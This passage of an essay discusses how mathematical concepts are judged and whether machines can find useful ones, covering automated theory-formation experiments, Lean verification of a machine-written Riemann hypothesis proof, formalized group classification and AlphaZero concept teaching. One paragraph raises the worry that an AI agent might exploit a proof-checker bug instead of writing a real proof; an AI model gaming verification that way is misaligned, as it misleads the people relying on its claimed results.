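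Tappenden admits that anyone can invent a function that includes a given one as a special case. Artin's law is more impressive because the research behind it connected reciprocity to subjects such as elliptic functions and the division of circles, and explained a coincidence that the elementary proofs had left mysterious. People had to judge what counted as an explanation, but the Legendre symbol's reappearance in a much broader theory did not depend on their taste.

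The definition that introduces a term need not be the best one. Tappenden suggests that the "real definition" of the Legendre symbol is now the one that comes from the Artin symbol. The word "prime" has a similar history. A prime has no divisors except 1 and itself, and if it divides a product, it divides one of the factors. These two properties are equivalent for natural numbers greater than 1, but among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are integers, a number can have the first without the second. For example, the only divisors of 2 are 1, 2 and their negatives, yet 2 divides 6, which equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), without dividing either of those factors. Algebraic number theorists gave the name "prime" to the second property because the most important theorems depend on it.

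A definition written with a network's 180,000 weights could likewise be a first version that someone later replaces with a better one, so its ugliness would not be enough to reject it. But the Legendre symbol helped with proofs almost immediately, and it is hard to see what anyone could prove with the 180,000 weights before that happens.

### Euler's formula and the meaning of "polyhedron"

In *Proofs and Refutations*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos used the history of Euler's polyhedron formula to argue that proofs change the concepts they are about. In 1758, Euler proposed that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. Augustin-Louis Cauchy later gave a proof that seems to work for any solid:

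1. Remove one face and stretch the rest of the surface flat.
2. Draw diagonals until every remaining face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same.
3. Remove triangles from the outside, one at a time, in an order that also leaves V − E + F unchanged.
4. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Putting back the face from step 1 gives 2.

Then Simon L'Huilier described a solid shaped like a picture frame. With mitred corners, it has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, so V − E + F = 0. Cauchy's argument fails at the first step, because the frame still cannot be flattened after one face is removed.

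One response was to say that a picture frame is not a polyhedron. This protects the formula, but we learn nothing from it. Lakatos preferred to find the step in the proof that fails and make it a condition of the theorem. The formula then holds for every polyhedron that one can flatten after removing a face, a new class of solids that came from the failed proof.

Mathematicians eventually found that V − E + F = 2 − 2g, where g is the number of holes. They still had to say what a hole was, and the answer became part of *homology*, which describes shapes with algebra. For a surface, homology gives three numbers. The number b₀ counts separate pieces, b₁ counts independent loops that do not enclose a patch of the surface, and b₂ counts enclosed spaces. Henri Poincaré is generally credited with proving that

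V − E + F = b₀ − b₁ + b₂.

A sphere has Euler characteristic 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. A picture frame has one loop around the opening and another around the wood, so its Euler characteristic is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

This suggests that familiarity doesn't decide which definitions survive. Mathematicians had to redefine the familiar words "polyhedron" and "hole" because their everyday meanings were too vague to support a theorem. They kept homology, though it was unfamiliar, because it explained the exceptions.

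### Concepts that make new calculations available

Asvin G. (2026), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, describes how a new concept can have such an effect. If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the remaining 62 squares?

Each failed attempt to place the dominoes rules out only one arrangement, but the colours of the squares show that none can work. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each.

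Asvin G. defines a concept as anything that reshapes a search. An *implicit concept* changes which existing moves one tries first, as a chess player's sense of danger does. An *explicit concept* adds a new move, such as "count the colours" for people who had thought only about placing dominoes.

The definition of colour can be eliminated by replacing "white" with "the row number plus the column number is even". It can still determine whether someone finds a proof, because it changes which calculation they think of doing.

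Asvin G. lists five things that make a concept good: it gets more information out of each step, helps with a whole family of problems, divides a hard problem into parts that can be checked separately, raises new questions, and reveals a structure that different fields share. Colouring the chessboard, for example, raises the question of whether unequal numbers of black and white squares are the only obstacle to covering the board with dominoes when two squares are missing. Ralph Gomory proved that they are, by showing that dominoes can always cover the rest if the missing squares have different colours.

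Asvin G. thinks the saving in length that compression models measure is not enough to judge a definition by. A definition can shorten every known proof in a subject without suggesting anything new to prove.

Familiarity is not on the list, but most of the items depend on who is searching. People calculate slowly and make mistakes in long arguments, so a concept that replaces a thousand cases with one helps them a great deal. It may be of little use to a computer that can check the thousand cases in a second. A concept could therefore be fruitful for people and not for machines, or the other way round.

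### FERMAT and EvoAbstract

Some researchers have tried to build machines that look for fruitful concepts. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) presents FERMAT, a software environment in which a program develops a small theory. The program starts with a few concepts and applies nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures. One rule turns the relation "x × z = y" into "there is a z such that x × z = y", which defines "x divides y". An automated prover then tries to prove or refute the conjectures.

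The number of possible definitions grows so quickly that the program needs a way to score how useful each concept is to build on. In the team's method, EvoAbstract, a language model writes scoring functions as short programs, tests them in FERMAT, and uses the best to write more. From time to time, another call to a language model picks out useful pieces of code and stores them for reuse.

To test a scoring function, the team let it guide FERMAT for 60 seconds at a time and counted how many items on a target list FERMAT reached. The number theory list had 180 definitions, theorems and conjectures, mostly from an introductory textbook. Another list had 67 items about a finite field, a number system with 27 elements.

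| Scoring method in FERMAT | Targets reached from zero, "add one" and equality | Targets reached from basic arithmetic | Targets reached in the finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Prefer concepts that took few steps to build | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Evolved functions, without stored code | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The program started with zero, "add one" and equality, and developed addition, multiplication, divisibility and a function that counts divisors. It also reached prime numbers when it started from basic arithmetic.

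The third row is an *ablation*, a version of the system with one part removed to see what that part contributes. Without stored code, the method did better in two of the three settings. In the other, EvoAbstract's lead was small compared with the standard deviation between its runs (10.5). Tsoukalas and colleagues think the stored code sped up early progress but later made the new programs too similar. The code belonged to the scoring functions, so this ablation does not test whether new mathematical definitions are useful.

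*Productivity*, an older measure that the team tried, comes closer to fruitfulness. It counts how many later concepts the program built from a given one. The team included it in an equal mixture of hand-written measures, which scored 6.6, 5.9 and 3.9, worse than preferring concepts that took few steps to build. This is weak evidence against productivity, since other measures in the mixture did badly by themselves.

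### Recovering homology from polyhedra

*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system can rediscover the link between V − E + F and homology from examples and some linear algebra. The test comes from the history of Euler's formula.

The examples were surfaces divided into triangles, including spheres and doughnut-shaped tori. Two tables of numbers described each surface, one recording which vertices lie at the ends of each edge and the other recording which edges surround each triangle. The system could use each table's height, width, rank and nullity. It wasn't given V − E + F or b₁, but it could build both, because V, E and F are heights and widths of the tables, and b₁ is the nullity of the first table minus the rank of the second. That nullity counts independent loops of edges, and that rank counts independent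 loops that enclose patches of the surface. For a tetrahedron, both numbers are three, so b₁ = 0.

The system had two competing agents. The Conjecturing agent looked for formulas that fit the surfaces and combined them into statements. The Skeptical agent controlled how much attention each surface received, and tried to stop the other agent from reaching a provable statement. The Conjecturing agent earned its main reward when a prover working in Lean proved a statement that also passed some checks for triviality. It also earned a little for longer statements, and neither reward was defined in terms of homology.

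The team then removed parts of the system. These are the results for spheres and tori:

| Version of the system | Statements with V − E + F | Statements with b₁ | Proved statements that use either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.5% | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| No reward for provability | 2.4% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| No Skeptical agent | 2.4% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| Formula-fitting alone, without learning | 0% | 0% | 0% |

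Removing the reward for proofs barely changed the rate for V − E + F but cut the rate for b₁ by more than 40%. Aggarwal and colleagues see a parallel with history, in which Euler noticed V − E + F by counting, while homology grew out of attempts at proof. When they added random noise to the provability score, b₁ appeared in only 2.0% of statements, less often than when they removed the reward entirely.

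On this data, only the full system produced statements that connected V − E + F with homology, and they were weaker than "recovering homology" suggests. One of them amounts to "if b₁ = 0, then V − E + F is not 0", for surfaces in one piece with a distinct inside and outside. In the well-known theorem, V − E + F is exactly 2. One published statement contains "= 2", but its assumptions include both b₁ = 0 and b₁ = 2, which contradict each other, so any conclusion would follow from them. On a more varied set of surfaces, the system found that if V − E + F = b₂, then b₀ = b₁, which is closer to Poincaré's formula.

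Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of describing shapes with algebra was itself a breakthrough, and the system received its surfaces in that form. They still think they have essentially met a challenge from the mathematician Michael Harris, who asked whether a machine could rediscover V − E + F. Harris's version was harder because the machine would have had to start from Euclid's axioms and make its own constructions.

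### Familiarity in the test

Both experiments measured success by the recovery of concepts people already have. FERMAT gives a reward of 1 for an item on the textbook list and 0 for anything else, so a program that invented a new concept very important to number theory would get no reward for it. Every target could also be reached with the rules the team had supplied. EvoAbstract then fitted its scoring functions to the same list, much as Gangloff fitted weights to the theorems people had singled out.

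This objection applies less to the homology experiment, because its rewards did not depend on a list of concepts. But people chose the surfaces and the ingredients, and decided afterwards which formulas counted as interesting. If the system had found an equally useful combination of ranks and nullities that nobody had named, the percentages in the table would not have included it.

Known concepts are a reasonable place to start. If a reward that ignores human vocabulary repeatedly leads to concepts that people found valuable, there is some reason to trust it where nobody knows the answer. This defence applies better to the homology experiment than to EvoAbstract, which learned from the answers. It would also apply to EvoAbstract if a scoring function evolved on number theory did well in an unrelated field.

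### Tests that do not need a list of known concepts

Barkeshli and colleagues suggest several ways to test whether a machine's new definitions are useful.

The simplest test is to measure how much a definition shortens an existing body of mathematics, after subtracting the length of the definition itself. Suppose 40 proofs each contain the same condition, which takes 30 symbols to write. Replacing it with one symbol saves 40 × 29 = 1,160 symbols, and the definition adds 30, so the net saving is 1,130. This test would quickly identify the definitions that experts complained about in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), a review of Lean code written largely by an AI agent. One definition saved a single character of typing, and a dozen others were useful in only one proof. But because the test counts only savings in mathematics that people have already written, a concept that opened a new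 subject would score badly at first.

Another option is to count how often other results use a definition, as *Lean Census* (2026) does for AI-written Lean libraries. But a machine can inflate this count without limit. For any newly defined set of numbers, it can prove that every member n satisfies n + 1 > n, n + 2 > n, and so on, and each of these theorems uses the definition. Tappenden similarly argues that every theorem has infinitely many consequences, so what matters is whether they are significant.

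Mathlib's contributors test a definition on theorems they care about. According to *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries* (2025), they often try several versions of a definition, formalise standard theorems about each, and discard the versions that are awkward to use. This works well for known concepts, but a concept that a machine has just invented has no standard theorems to test it on.

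Barkeshli and colleagues' most promising idea is to test a system on problems instead of concepts. They propose drawing random *Diophantine equations*, polynomial equations to be solved in whole numbers. The system has to find the solutions or prove something about why it can't. To grade a concept, one could run the same prover for the same time with and without that concept, and compare how many equations the prover resolves.

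The Legendre symbol would probably do well on this test. For example, the equation x² = 7y + 3 has no whole-number solutions because (3/7) = −1, and trying values of x and y one by one would never prove that. The symbol would earn credit even if the graders had never seen it before, and nobody would have chosen the individual equations. There would always be room for improvement, since no algorithm can decide for every Diophantine equation whether it has a solution.

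Someone would still have to choose how to sample the equations. If most were simple equations about squares, the Legendre symbol would look more important than it is. If most had many variables and high powers, the prover might resolve almost none of them, and every concept would score close to zero. Several unrelated kinds of problem would help, because a concept that improved results on all of them would be less likely to have scored well because of one person's choice. Barkeshli and colleagues also suggest classifying all the structures that satisfy given axioms, and finding out whether a simply defined set is finite.

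Measuring fruitfulness probably requires deciding which theorems matter, since a measure that counts all consequences equally is worthless. But people can choose the questions without choosing the concepts used to answer them. Sixteenth-century algebraists wanted to solve cubic equations, and that familiar goal led them to accept √−1, which was new to them.

It is harder to judge a concept by what it makes provable if its main value lies in questions nobody has asked yet. Barkeshli and colleagues imagine a society of AI systems that pose their own problems and keep the concepts they continue to use. A new concept could then build up a long record of use much faster than the Legendre symbol did. That record would be weak evidence of the concept's value if the systems posed only problems that suited their own concepts, so Barkeshli and colleagues would also track how often people use the concepts.

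## Which parts of a machine-written proof people must be able to read

People who want mathematics to stay familiar and people who judge concepts by what they make provable can agree that humans should choose the questions. They disagree about whether humans must also be able to follow the proof. Those who think not say that people only have to read the statement and can leave the rest to a proof checker, just as nobody needs to know how Euler found the divisor 641. The machine-written proofs of 2026 are useful evidence because several are too long for anyone to read.

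### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The series 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … has a finite sum only when the complex number s has real part greater than 1. Exactly one differentiable function extends this sum to all other complex numbers except 1. That function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which number theorists call the trivial zeros. Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all other zeros have real part 1/2. If he was right, this limits as tightly as possible how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

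On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's model. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a prose version was more than 250,000 pages long and that Alpöge chose not to publish it. He released only Lean code, which has 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and almost no comments.

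A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. They applied four checks that Kevin Buzzard had set out on Xena eight days before the release:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement, and not a different one with the same name.
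4. The proof is valid and does not exploit a bug in Lean.

Programs can do nearly all the work for the last three. The first needs people, and here they had done the work in advance, because the statement was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that put it there. In ordinary notation, it reads:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2.

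Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so −2(n + 1) runs through −2, −4, −6 and so on. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because a Lean function must have a value at every input, even where ζ is undefined.

A number theorist can read this statement in a minute, but the symbol ζ stands for a definition elsewhere in the library. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that definition, and Mathlib also contains proofs that the function equals the series whenever the real part of s is greater than 1 and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, apart from its value at 1, so these theorems show that the definition is right even to someone who finds its code hard to follow.

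The definition was in the library before anyone had a proof to check, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the hypothesis easier to prove. If Alpöge's code had included its own definition of ζ, the communities would have had to read that first.

Someone could keep the name `RiemannHypothesis` but change the library code it depends on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled this out by checking that the Mathlib files in the build matched the official ones byte for byte. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because an extra axiom could have assumed the hypothesis.

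The fourth check mattered more in 2026 than it would have a few years earlier. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it had promised, although Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked to. He had just built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. It accepted all 1,468,418 declarations (definitions, theorems and other entries) in Alpöge's proof in a little over three minutes.

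### Inside the 17 million lines

Lean's kernel checked the lemmas inside the proof as strictly as the final theorem, whatever terms they used. Those terms don't have to mean what their names suggest. Suppose the code defined "theta lift" differently from number theorists. Anyone who read the lemmas about it would be misled, but the definition wouldn't change what the final theorem says, because the statement of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't use the term. Explicit definitions are conservative, so a badly chosen one inside the proof may stop the proof from working, but it cannot turn a false statement about ζ into a theorem.

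The code seems to contain few concepts that are new to mathematics, though nobody has read enough of it to be sure. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports on a volunteer project that mapped the code. The final argument needed only 6.6% of the proof. The rest built tools for it, many of them from established theories whose concepts already had names in the literature but were missing from Mathlib.

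A few terms look like inventions. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the code, the last stage derives the hypothesis from two conditions called `TopG` and `VWinAt`. The guide describes one difficult estimate, that certain weighted sums over primes up to x stay below roughly √x throughout long ranges of arbitrarily large x. A zero with real part 3/4 would make these sums swing by roughly x^(3/4). At x = 10¹², ignoring constant factors, they would swing by about a billion, while the estimate limits them to about a million, so the estimate rules out such a zero.

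The estimate relies on theta lifts, a standard construction that turns one highly symmetric function into another. The proof uses a strangely long chain of them, about √x in a row, which is about a thousand when x = 1,000,000. Maier notes that Alpöge credits Claude with this idea. Specialists have a name for the individual steps, but the combination was unfamiliar even to Alpöge.

Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. Zador's map sorts the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof covers 12 fields, more than any of the other four proofs, and 29% of the links between its steps cross from one field to another. These figures are rough, because Zador is not a mathematician and generated the map automatically. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, another map of the code,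 used a program to assign each file to a field, and a language model that read the same files agreed with the program only about half the time. A truly new concept could easily have been assigned to an existing field.

The machine-written proof settled the Riemann Hypothesis, although nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end when the communities certified it. Mathematicians could follow how the estimate leads to the hypothesis, but not why the estimate holds, and an early draft guide by the number theorist Michael Rubinstein still left thirteen steps as unproved assumptions. A 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written by hand, had appeared at about the same time. People could at least try to follow its argument, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

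Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. Volunteers had found that deleting unused code could save only about 8%, so the shorter proof had to be written afresh. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that six proof checkers accepted the short version and that its theorem statements were identical to the originals. Nobody therefore had to vet the statements again, even though Sernau's team had replaced over 99% of the code.

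The internal definitions would matter to anyone who wanted to use one of the 819,000 theorems and lemmas for another purpose. If a number theorist cites a lemma about theta lifts, that lemma becomes the statement of interest, and someone has to read how the code defines "theta lift".

### The generalized hypothesis and the OpenAI papers

Alpöge's code also proves four statements that he defined in a file of his own. They extend the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions, which replace the numerators in the zeta series with a repeating pattern of numbers called a Dirichlet character. The Legendre symbol (n/7) is one such character, and it gives the series

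1 + 1/2ˢ − 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ − 1/5ˢ − 1/6ˢ + 0 + …

The generalized hypothesis is that, for every Dirichlet character, every zero with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2.

The communities' certificate covers only the original hypothesis. But Loeffler and Stoll's project had also put Dirichlet L-functions in Mathlib, so the four new statements needed only a few lines beyond the vetted definitions. Sutherland matched all five theorems against a file that imported only Mathlib. Rubinstein published them exactly as they appear in Lean and explained why they have the intended meaning. Fewer people vouched for the four new statements than for the first, but they had much less to read.

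Reading the statements also shows the scope of the result. Many number theorists use the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for a claim about much broader families of L-functions than the code covers. No proof checker could have detected this difference, because the name is not part of the formal statement.

Some of the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 have larger mismatches. Of the 290 that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) have code that does not state the main theorem. One of them, paper 194, contains a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Xena calls this an impressive achievement in itself, but a reader who saw a proof of Lech's conjecture next to Lean code that compiles could easily conclude that Lean had checked the conjecture. Corollary 5.4 is true and its proof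 is correct, so readers can notice the mismatch only by comparing the formal statement with the one in the paper.

### The classification of finite simple groups

To understand the statements of some theorems, people must first read thousands of lines of definitions. One example is the classification of finite simple groups. A finite group is a finite collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing one transformation after another gives a transformation in the collection, and so does undoing one. Finite groups break down into *simple groups*, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

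About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to produce a Lean version with 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published arguments. In one case, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem and took another route. The published arguments contained errors even though they used terms that specialists knew well.

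The weak point is the statement, which is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, in a file that imports more than 250,000 lines of that library's code. About 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they contain the relevant definitions. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib, and Buzzard wrote in November that he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of them. He added that by far the strongest evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's code proves it.

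### When a proof is evidence for a definition

A wrong definition often makes a statement false, and then no proof of it exists. Buzzard's remark is therefore not circular, though it can seem so because a proof establishes only the statement as written. A small version of the classification shows which mistakes an attempted proof would expose. It says that every simple group with at most six elements is cyclic of order 2, 3 or 5. The cyclic group of order 5, for instance, consists of the rotations of a regular pentagon. Someone typing this classification into Lean could make several mistakes.

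| Mistake | Effect on the statement | Would the attempt to prove it expose the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 6 instead of 5 | False, because the group of order 5 is missing | Yes |
| Adding 6 to the list | True, with a useless entry | No |
| Swapping the names of the groups of order 2 and 3 | True | No |
| Defining "simple" too narrowly | True, but covers fewer groups | No |

Axiom's proof is therefore strong evidence that no sporadic group is missing from the list. An error in the definition of a sporadic group would usually remove that group from the list. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) describes an earlier Lean statement of the classification, without a proof, that defined most of the sporadic groups by *presentations*. A presentation is a list of basic transformations and the equations they satisfy. A single transformation a with a⁵ = 1 gives the cyclic group of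 order 5, while a⁶ = 1 gives the cyclic group of order 6, which is not simple. A wrong exponent in the definition of a sporadic group would most likely produce a different group. The real one would then be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false.

The proof is much weaker evidence that the list has no superfluous entries or that each name belongs to the right group. Establishing this requires theorems about the entries themselves. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs fifteen of the sporadic groups separately and proves that they are simple and have the expected number of elements. A proof that Tau Ceti's versions are the same groups as Höhn's would rule out both mistakes for those fifteen. The other eleven, including the Monster, would still need checking. Counting elements is not always enough to identify a group, because two different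 simple groups have 20,160 elements. Höhn uses a finer count to tell apart two infinite families whose members have equal sizes.

A mistake in the definition of "simple" would be more serious. If the definition covered only groups in which the order of the transformations never matters, every simple group would be cyclic of prime order, and proving the classification would be an undergraduate exercise rather than the longest proof in mathematics. Mathlib already defines simple groups, and anyone who checks the classification should confirm that the theorem uses that definition.

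In general, a successful proof supports a definition to the extent that a wrong definition would have made the proof impossible. For example, Mathlib gives a series with no finite sum the value 0, so a zeta function ζ defined by its series alone would equal 0 at every s with real part 1 or less. The Riemann hypothesis would be false for this function, so nobody could prove it. But if someone had mistakenly defined ζ as the constant function 1, it would have no zeros, and the hypothesis would be trivially true. A long proof offers only a little reassurance against this kind of mistake, since a machine may take a very long route to an easy result.

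Consequences that do not use the doubtful term give stronger reassurance. Maier notes that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with earlier Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Under this inequality, the sum of the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 is less than e^γ × n × ln(ln n), where e^γ is about 1.781. For n = 10,080, the sum is 39,312 and the limit is about 39,877. The inequality starts after 5,040 because the sum there is 19,344, which exceeds the limit of about 19,237. Someone who distrusts Mathlib's definition of ζ can still read this result, and defining ζ as a constant function would not have helped to derive it.

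The Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture adds more than 10,000 lines to Mathlib and, unlike the classification, has no proof to support them. Even a future proof would be weaker evidence that the definitions are correct than Axiom's proof was for the classification. Mathematicians already had good reasons to believe the classification, so they expected a correct formal statement to be provable. Nobody knows whether the Hodge conjecture is true, and a faulty definition could turn a false conjecture into a provable statement. Until there is a proof, people can read the definitions or test them on known cases. For example, Solomon Lefschetz proved the simplest case in the 1920s, and someone should be able to prove it in Lean using the new definitions.

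Better references to the source text would make the reading easier. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a library of some 16 million lines based on a 7,500-page reference work in algebraic geometry. Every entry has a tag that links it to the original text. This helps a geometer find the passage a definition is supposed to match, but somebody still has to compare the two.

### What a reader needs from each term

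The terms inside a proof have to be expressible, but they don't have to be familiar. The Lean and Mathlib communities could not have certified the Riemann hypothesis in a day if they had needed to be familiar with every term in the proof. They needed to understand ζ, and did, but they did not need to know what `VWinAt` meant.

People must read the formal definitions of the terms in a theorem's statement, even when the terms have familiar names. Specialists have known the sporadic groups, including the Monster, for decades, but that doesn't mean they have read the code that defines them. The definitions don't strictly have to be in Mathlib, because experts could review Tau Ceti's 5,600 lines where they are. Mathlib mattered for the Riemann hypothesis because its reviewers had already checked the definitions and had no stake in the proof.

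All these definitions were meant to match something mathematicians already knew. The formal definition of a pattern without a name may be the first anyone has written, in which case it has no older meaning to misrepresent. For example, a knot might satisfy a condition D when a certain trained network's output is positive. Checking a Lean definition of D only requires confirming that it performs the network's calculation with the same weights, which a program can do. In the theorem "every hyperbolic knot that satisfies D has a positive signature", a knot theorist would have to vet the definitions of "hyperbolic", "knot" and "signature". They could then apply the theorem to any hyperbolic knot by running the network, without knowing what D has to do with signatures.

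## Whether people can learn concepts that machines find first

A knot theorist might come to understand the network-defined condition D by working with it, as algebraists did with √−1. Some critics would keep D out of mathematics because nobody understands it. But if familiarity comes from using a concept, people could accept a definition that resembles nothing they already know.

The history of √−1 supports this, but people invented √−1, and Bombelli could explain how he used it. When a machine finds a concept first, nobody understands it well enough to teach it. The best experiment on whether people can still learn such a concept comes from chess.

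### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside it for ideas that people lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

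AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the team took the continuation that AlphaZero chose and several that it rated lower. They then looked for a *concept vector*, a list of weights that gives the network's internal activity a higher score along the chosen continuation than along the others. Suppose the activity consisted of only three numbers, which were 2, 5 and 1 in the chosen continuation and 2, 3 and 4 in a worse one. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 would work, because they give scores of 5 and 3. Many other weights would also work, so the team used a method that favours lists with mostly zeros. They selected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. This made the concepts more likely to be ones that AlphaZero had learned late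 in training.

Many candidate vectors fitted only one position or matched something players already knew, so the team applied two filters. For the *teachability* filter, they collected more positions that fitted each vector. As the student, they chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions, tested it on the rest, and compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

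For the *novelty* filter, the team measured how well they could rebuild each vector from the network's activity during AlphaZero's games and, separately, during grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better fit, which removed another 27.1%. Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both filters. Because the novelty filter compares only games, a concept that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could pass it.

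One surviving concept appears in a position where a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreated to e3. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the defences around Black's king, and a few moves later White can sacrifice the queen. Without the pawn on h6, White would be losing. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it is not clear exactly what the two positions have in common.

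Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to the grandmasters. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster in the AlphaZero study | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
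| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. It improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. On the concept with the bishop detour, it rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

The study had only four participants and about 50 puzzles in each round, so it is a proof of concept, as the team acknowledges. The grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves, though Schut and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because players at this level look for such moves anyway. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped to test this explanation. The experiment with machine students included a similar comparison. Training on one concept's positions also improved their play on random positions, by more than training on random positions did, so some of what they learned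 was general. I am fairly confident that the grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero, but less confident that they learned these particular concepts.

### What the teachability filter leaves out

The student in the teachability filter was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the teacher. This makes the filter good at removing vectors that fit one position by accident or don't help with choosing a move. But the student had the same design and inputs as the teacher, so a concept that is easy for this kind of network and impossible for a person would pass. The filter could also reject an idea that a person would understand from one sentence of explanation but a network could not learn from a few examples.

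The 13 concepts were therefore unusually easy to learn from examples, at least for a machine. The study doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, and the filter may have removed the strangest ones. Some evidence suggests that strong chess networks contain a lot of unfamiliar material. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers.

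The grandmasters could partly apply a concept that nobody could put into words, whereas D has an exact definition but nobody has learned it. Chess players need only the skill, but mathematicians also need a definition, because a theorem has to be about something specific.

### New words for machine concepts

Schut's team used puzzles partly to avoid having to put what AlphaZero had learned into words. Been Kim, a member of that team, also co-wrote *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025). She and her coauthors argue that people and machines have different concepts and need new words to communicate about them. They think a good new word is general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. They demonstrated the idea with one word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied.

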